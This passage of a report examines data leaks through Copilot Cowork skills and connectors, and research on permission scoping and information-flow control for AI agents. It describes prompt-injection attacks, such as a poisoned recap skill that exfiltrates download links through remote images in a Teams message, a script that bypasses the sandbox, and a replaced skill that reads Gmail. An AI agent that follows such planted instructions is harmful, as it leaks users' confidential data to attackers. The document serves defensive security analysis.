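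A draft email could leak data even if nobody sends it. Cowork is always allowed to save drafts, and if Outlook loads remote images when the employee opens one to check it, the image request could carry data out. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The new setting does not apply to connectors, so employees can still choose "Always allow" for a tool that writes to another company's system. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft requires government customers to explicitly approve every action in Cowork, including those in automated tasks. Microsoft has therefore built the control that Heil was looking for, but does not appear to offer it to other customers.

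### What a person can judge from the card

Microsoft's descriptions make approval sound more complete than it is. When the preview opened, Microsoft told administrators in *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* that Cowork required explicit approval before sending emails or Teams messages, and that they did not need to prepare. In September, Microsoft was still telling users, "You approve each action before it happens." In PromptArmor's demonstration, the employee got no approval card, and the list of completed steps did not show the message's malicious content.

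When a card appears, it should show the full content of an email or message, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. Some cards also show a risk level, and "Show parameters" opens the technical details. An employee can use this information to catch a wrong recipient, an unexpected attachment or a paragraph that doesn't belong in the email.

The Teams leak would have been harder to catch, because a readable preview normally shows an image without its web address. The preview also has to avoid loading remote images, since that would send the download links to the attacker while the employee was still deciding.

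A card also describes only one action, while the harm may depend on earlier actions. For example, a comment on a ticket can contain a paragraph from a confidential contract. The employee sees the paragraph but would not recognise the problem unless the card also showed which contract it came from and who can read the ticket. Employees have even less to judge when an extension uses background scripts, because Cowork runs these without displaying individual steps.

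Microsoft tells users that they are responsible for actions Copilot takes on their behalf. That is fair when someone approves an email to the wrong customer, but much less fair when the information they needed to judge the action is in an image address or a script, or when Cowork never asked for their approval.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests may start clicking without reading, which security specialists call approval fatigue. KBY Technologies expects employees to choose "Always allow" for a connector tool, usually within a week. This is plausible, but it is the company's own reading of how people behave, not a measurement. There is little public evidence of how carefully employees read Cowork's approval cards.

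A simple calculation shows why it matters. A card stops an attack only if the employee reads it carefully and also recognises the problem:

chance of stopping the attack = share of cards read carefully × chance of recognising the problem

If an employee reads one approval card in five and would recognise half of the malicious ones, the chance of catching a malicious request is 10%. If the company then requires more approvals and the employee reads only one card in ten, the chance falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how adding approval requests can make the existing ones less effective.

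If an employee has approved all future runs of a scheduled task, nobody checks its messages, so nobody can catch a leak before it is sent. Showing an approval card for each message is better, even if few people read it carefully, and it also stops the task from sending anything while the employee is on holiday.

When several actions are waiting for approval in Cowork, Microsoft offers an "Approve All" button. This saves time when an employee has asked for twelve meeting invitations, but the employee could also approve a malicious request in the same list.

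It seems better for Cowork to request approval less often and for more unusual actions. It could send a plain message to a regular colleague without interruption, but pause when a message has a new outside recipient, a download link or a remote image. "Restrict" with a short list of partners works somewhat like this for email. Staff still have to take the time to open and send each remaining draft, but the requests they see should be rarer and easier to take seriously.

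### What the audit log can do afterwards

Microsoft 365's unified audit log records Cowork's activity. Heil notes that this includes adding or sharing a plugin, and Microsoft says it also includes the browser tasks that Cowork starts. If a plugin turned out to be malicious, an investigator could use the log to find out who added it and when.

A theft is harder to recognise in such a log because most of its steps look like ordinary work. In the Teams leak, Cowork opened recent documents and messaged its user, as it would for a genuine weekly recap. The download links needed no sign-in, so any record of the download might not identify who made it. Alerting on Cowork messages that contain download links would probably be more useful than alerting on every message it sends.

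Even a quick alert may come too late, because the attacker can download a file as soon as the link arrives. The company can't delete the attacker's copy, so disabling the link and removing the skill only prevent further theft.

Encryption is a partial exception. A sensitivity label can encrypt a file so that readers have to sign in with an authorised account, and the file stays encrypted after it is downloaded. A thief with only the link then couldn't read the file. The label has to be applied before the theft, and it wouldn't protect text that Cowork had already read and copied into a message.

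The log still helps a company limit the damage. Investigators can look for other employees with the same plugin, stop scheduled tasks and work out which documents the attacker probably took. The company can then warn the people whose data those documents contain and change any passwords in them, which makes the stolen passwords useless. It can't do the same for a stolen negotiating position or a customer's medical history.

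## What permission scoping would need to look like

A skill has no account or permissions of its own, so Cowork follows its instructions using the employee's access. Permission scoping would give each skill fewer permissions than the employee has, then limit those further to what the current task needs.

Three sets of actions describe the difference. An action here means an operation with its target and any recipient, such as "read the budget file" or "send this message to Ana".

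- *U* is what the user can do.
- *G* is what the user or the organisation has granted to the extension.
- *T* is what the current task needs.

A text skill currently acts with *U*, although some actions need approval. Scoping would limit it to the actions that are in all three sets:

*U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

Suppose an employee can open 40,000 documents and edited 30 of them this week, including six for one project. A recap skill with access to only the week's files could read those 30 documents. If the employee asked for a recap of that project only, the skill could read just the six.

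Limits on single actions don't prevent every leak, because two permitted actions can do harm together. A task may need to read a salary file and to message a customer, but the salaries should not end up in the message. Scoping therefore needs a separate rule for where data may go. Data *d* may enter a channel *c*, such as an email or a chat, only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data:

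readers(*c*) ⊆ readers(*d*)

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar structure, with a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier that works out what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. Forbidding combinations is simpler than tracking data, but it could block a harmless message to the customer just because the agent had read the salary file.

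### Harm within the declared permissions

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines a malicious plugin as one that acts outside its declared permissions while also doing its legitimate job. Let *B* be the operations the plugin performs, π(*o*) the permissions that operation *o* requires, and *P* the permissions the plugin declares. The plugin is malicious if

⋃ π(*o*) ⊄ *P*, taking the union over every *o* in *B*

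Ge's definition fits a skill that declares access to a calendar and then collects SSH keys, and it is also enforceable. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a skill cannot access any resource beyond its declared capabilities, so a plugin that is malicious in Ge's sense could not succeed there.

A skill that stays within its declared permissions could still steal files. Ge notes that skill authors write these declarations themselves. PromptArmor's recap skill could have declared that it reads the user's files and sends messages to the user, and the Teams leak would have stayed within that declaration. If a skill is malicious only when it exceeds its declaration, one that declares every permission can never count as malicious.

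In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a skill's actions with the user's request. They call an action over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. One real skill, "deep-work", records and graphs periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a report on the last seven days, the skill also sends the report to an outside Telegram recipient and collects the computer's command history.

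SkillScope generates tasks for a skill, removes a suspicious action and checks whether the task still succeeds. It found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%), though many of these may be careless rather than malicious. It can also rewrite a skill so that such an action runs only when the task requires it. In tests, this reduced the number of over-privileged actions that ran by 88.56%, and the legitimate tasks still worked.

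The remote images in the Teams leak would probably fail this test, because a recap works without them. The test is less useful when the necessary action is also the harmful one. A translation skill has to send text to a translation service, so that step would pass even if the service's owner were stealing the text. Somebody still has to decide which recipients may have the data.

### What existing permissions can and cannot express

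Microsoft Graph has permissions that can limit an app to particular SharePoint sites, lists or files. An app with the "Sites.Selected" permission, for example, cannot open any site until someone with the necessary authority grants it access to that site. When the app acts for a user, it can open only what both the app and the user are allowed to open.

However, these grants belong to a registered app, and Cowork's text skills are not separate apps, so a grant to Cowork would apply to the recap skill and every other skill the employee uses. It would also last until someone revoked it, so it would not be limited to a single task.

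Google Drive's "drive.file" permission comes closer to *T*. It limits an app to files the app created and files the user opened with it or selected for it, usually in a file picker. Choosing a file grants access to it, so the user doesn't have to answer an abstract question about permissions. The permission would suit PromptArmor's document-checking skill, which needed only a contract and a proposal. It suits a recap less well, because the employee wants the assistant to find the files. For that task, Cowork could list the documents edited that week and let the employee remove some.

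Both permissions control which files an app can open, not what it does with the text afterwards. More generally, an OAuth scope, the named permission that comes with an access token, usually specifies an operation but not its target. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. The paper's system, PAuth, derives such a limit from the user's request. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

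In the standard skill format, the "allowed-tools" field only pre-approves the tools it lists, and other tools may still be available. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the specification does not require products to enforce the declaration. Pre-approval can also weaken security, because the skill's author chooses which actions skip the approval request.

The field would work as a permission grant only if it blocked every unlisted tool and someone other than the author approved the list. The list would also need more detail than tool names, because "send message" covers both a note to the employee and a message to a stranger.

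ChatGPT's 2023 plugins had a stricter boundary, since they could perform only the operations in their manifest, with defined types of input. According to Li and colleagues, adoption was low partly because the plugins required programming knowledge and could not describe complex procedures. Skills solved both problems by using ordinary language, which is much harder to limit.

### Checking each tool call

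Models are unreliable at limiting themselves to the least authority a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions an agent needs. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes allow each step. It gives a scope more weight if it allows more operations, then chooses the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the whole plan.

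Suppose a plan has to list calendar events and change one. One scope covers listing and allows 3 operations, another covers changes and allows 4, and a third covers both but allows 12. MiniScope would choose the first two, because their operations add up to 7 instead of 12. Real services are more complicated. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets have the same total, someone may still have to judge which is safer.

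MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. Zhu and colleagues also used it to examine connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six with broader permissions than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only. The companies may have changed these permissions since 2025.

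MiniScope cannot stop misuse within a scope. If the task needs permission to send email, a malicious instruction can cause the assistant to use the same permission to email an attacker.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that cover a tool's inputs as well as its name. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the initial rules, which allow the agent only to search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow again to allow messages to that name only.

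Progent compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. It applies narrower rules automatically but requires approval for broader ones. If an email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent would need new permission to send email before it could follow that instruction. The solver detects the added permission even if the planted text has misled the model that writes the rules.

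Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes expanded the agent's permissions. The 1.0% rate assumes the user approves every expansion, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Progent does not cover attacks that use only the permissions the task needs.

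### Tracking where data came from

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program. For a recap, the program might fetch the week's files, have them summarised and send the result to the user. A second model reads the files and writes the summary, but it has no tools. An instruction hidden in a file can therefore distort the summary but cannot add a recipient to the program.

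CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. But a vendor would have to rebuild its agent around the two models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

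*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels data to show who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines documents, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Chloe.

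FIDES applies two main rules:

1. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.
2. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first rule would block most office work if the planning model read every email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a label, such as "email 1", and gives the planning model only the label. Suppose a user wants a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. An isolated model reads the emails and returns yes or no. The planning model receives only that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. The isolated model then extracts the date and participants for the calendar tool.

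With these rules in force, none of the AgentDojo attacks genuinely succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks each system completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
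| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the work that the rules would otherwise have blocked, but it still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. This was partly because GPT-4o sometimes confused the labels. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models would probably do better still. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

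### When the planner reads the skill

These designs protect an agent whose instructions are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers control only the data that tools retrieve, and Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign. But a skill is part of the agent's instructions, so if CaMeL's planning model read PromptArmor's poisoned skill, it would include the preview step in the program it writes.

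Treating every skill as untrusted data would solve this, but the planning model could then no longer follow the skill's procedure, which is the reason for having a skill. The assistant could instead let the skill influence the plan but not set its own limits, by deriving *T* from the employee's request before opening the skill file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) similarly fixes an upper limit for a programming agent's whole task before the agent reads any text from the project.

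The rule about permitted readers still helps when the skill controls the plan, because it does not depend on who wrote the instructions. But it has to cover every recipient. Checking only the addressee would have allowed PromptArmor's Teams message, even though the attacker's server also received the download links.

Research on permissions for skills themselves has had more modest results. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a manifest of permissions, checks its actions while it runs, and forbids anything not authorised by the manifest or the user. In tests on the poisoned skills from *Skill-Inject*, this reduced the success rate of injections that could be legitimate in some settings from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of obviously harmful ones from 36.7% to 18.0%.

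About a fifth of the attacks therefore still worked, and SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens on average. The success rate can't be reliably compared with Progent's 1.0% because the benchmarks differ. Still, an attack through a skill is plausibly harder to stop, since it can use the permissions the skill needs. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as lists of allowed targets.

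### A grant for the weekly recap

For a simple recap that uses only documents, a useful grant to the recap skill would specify the data, the recipient and the form of the message.

```
Skill:      weekly-recap, approved version only
Read:       text of files the user edited in the last 7 days
Send:       one Teams message per run, to the user
Format:     plain text, no remote images, no web addresses
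Links:      no download links
Network:    no other access, directly or through another service
Otherwise:  refuse
```

The ban on web addresses is necessary because Teams may fetch a preview of a linked page, as it did in PromptArmor's earlier attack on Copilot Studio agents. Download links need their own line because Graph can include one in a file's details. A skill with permission to read a file could therefore also get a download link to it, and Cowork would have to remove that link before the skill's instructions could use it.

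*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which an agent needs limits, including which tools it can see, what it enters into them and how much data they return. The recap grant covers all three, while a list of tools would cover only the first.

The table shows how this grant would affect three of the attacks on Cowork if the attacker had put each one into the recap skill.

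| Attack | What would fail | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Teams leak | Obtaining the download links, and sending the remote images | Cowork filters file details and checks the finished message |
| Synchronisation-service leak | Reading Outlook, and contacting the attacker's server | Services outside the sandbox enforce the skill's grant |
| Replaced skill | Loading the altered file, and reading Gmail | Cowork keeps the grant and the approved version outside the user's OneDrive |

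The grant would provide two safeguards against the Teams leak. Cowork would remove download links, and if it missed one, the ban on images and web addresses would still keep the link out of the message. The skill could still send the employee a false or incomplete recap, because the grant allows it to write the recap.

The synchronisation-service leak is harder to stop. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass* shows that the script called that service and Cowork's Outlook tools directly, so both calls would still succeed if Cowork checked only the actions the model proposed.

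The services would therefore need a way to identify which skill made each request. Cowork could give each run a temporary credential limited to the skill's grant, and never give the script the employee's full authority. The Outlook server would then refuse to list messages, and the synchronisation service would refuse an outside address. Many products lack this kind of check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks that control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorise each call.

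The most important protection against a replaced skill is limiting the permission grant to the approved version. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system called ClosureBound that checks whether the skill in use, including everything it depends on, is the one that received the permission, so an altered file would have no grant.

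Elizabeth Wilson's newsletter skill, unlike the recap, needed access to Gmail. If its grant covered the whole mailbox and Cowork did not check the skill's version, the attack would still work. A grant for ten messages from listed newsletters would have kept the skill from reading the email with her credit card number. The rule about permitted readers would not have helped, because the attacker was using Wilson's own account.

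### Unknown needs and broad approvals

An employee often can't say in advance which files a task will need. A recap, for example, may mention a decision that only makes sense with a document from last month. A permission grant that covered every such case would be nearly as broad as the employee's own access.

Progent's results suggest starting with a narrow grant and extending it when necessary. Its initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% without reducing the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. For the recap, Cowork could ask for access to one named document and explain which file refers to it. If the employee refused, the recap would lack that detail.

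This works less well when the user delegates the decision, for example by asking Cowork to "deal with whatever is in Alice's email". Costa and colleagues found that many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks came from requests to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these requests, as intended, because it could not tell a legitimate instruction in the file from a planted one. A person would have to confirm the resulting action.

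However, people may approve too much, especially if they see many requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with MiniScope and found that between 18% and 60% of tasks needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. The users were simulated, so the figures do not measure how carefully real employees would read the requests.

An organisation can reduce the harm by setting limits that employees cannot override. Progent lets administrators define fixed rules that take priority over the rules for a task. A company could forbid any recap skill to create download links or contact an outside server, even if an employee approved it. The company would have to maintain those rules and handle exceptions. Progent's low attack success rate with automatic approval is encouraging, but attackers who knew the system could design requests that looked like a normal extension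 of the task.

Grants would be easier to manage if each common kind of skill had a standard one. An administrator could approve one grant for recaps and another for document comparison, and employees could use either without answering technical questions. A new skill that requested more than the standard grant for its category would stand out. A dishonest author could still claim that a skill belongs to a category with broad permissions, so the administrator would have to keep those categories few and check the skills in them.

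### Several skills in one conversation

Cowork can load several skills in a conversation, and their texts then share the model's context. When the model proposes an action, it may be impossible to tell which skill caused it, so the assistant needs a rule for combining the skills' permissions.

Suppose the recap skill can read the week's files and message the employee, while a customer-service skill can read one customer's record and email that customer. If Cowork combined their permissions, the recap skill could email the week's files to the customer, which neither skill's permissions allow alone. If Cowork allowed only what both skills are permitted to do, neither could do its job.

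A better solution is to run each skill in a separate context with its own permissions. The recap skill would return a finished summary, labelled with the people who may read it. The customer-service skill could use that summary only if the label included the customer. FIDES and CaMeL already keep untrusted text apart from the planning model in a similar way, and the programming agent in *Authority Is Not a String* gives each helper agent a share of the task's permissions.

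Separate contexts would make skills less convenient. A house-style skill has to influence the text that another skill writes, and passing drafts back and forth would take more time and model calls. Cowork could let skills with no data access share a context with one skill that had a grant. The house-style skill could still contain a malicious instruction, but that instruction could use only the other skill's grant and would be subject to the same rule about permitted readers.

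The labels would also have to persist as the employee continues the conversation. If Cowork put the recap back into the main context as ordinary text, a later skill could copy it into an email without any record of which files it came from. Treating the whole conversation as confidential would be safe, but would gradually prevent Cowork from sending anything to outsiders. Starting a new context for an unrelated task would avoid much of this problem, if Cowork carried over only what the employee selected.

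### Useful work that the rules block

A rule about permitted readers can block something an employee wants to do. For example, a project manager may need to email a client figures from an internal spreadsheet that the client does not have permission to open. The rule would block the email, even though sharing those figures is part of the manager's job.

Cowork could let the manager release the figures for that one message. The request would have to show the text, the file it came from and the new recipient, so that the manager could make an informed decision. A skill should not be able to approve the release or widen it from three figures to the whole spreadsheet.

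The rule also depends on accurate permissions. If a company has accidentally opened its salary reviews to all employees, FIDES would allow Cowork to send them to any employee. An overly strict setting would block legitimate work. Companies would need to correct old SharePoint permissions before relying on the labels, and many have years of documents to sort through.

Even correct labels leave a small gap. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emailed a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeded a certain amount, the email would reveal something about the budget whatever it contained. Preventing this completely would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading confidential data. Accepting that risk seems reasonable for an office assistant,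 since an attacker would need a great many such actions to reconstruct a document.

How much blocked work a company should accept depends on the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. A strict grant would interfere little with the recap, which needs only recent files and one plain message. It would interfere much more with an assistant that negotiates with suppliers by email, so that assistant's owner might reasonably keep a person in charge of sending. Vendors could start with scheduled tasks like the recap, because their needs change little from week to week and they run when nobody is watching.
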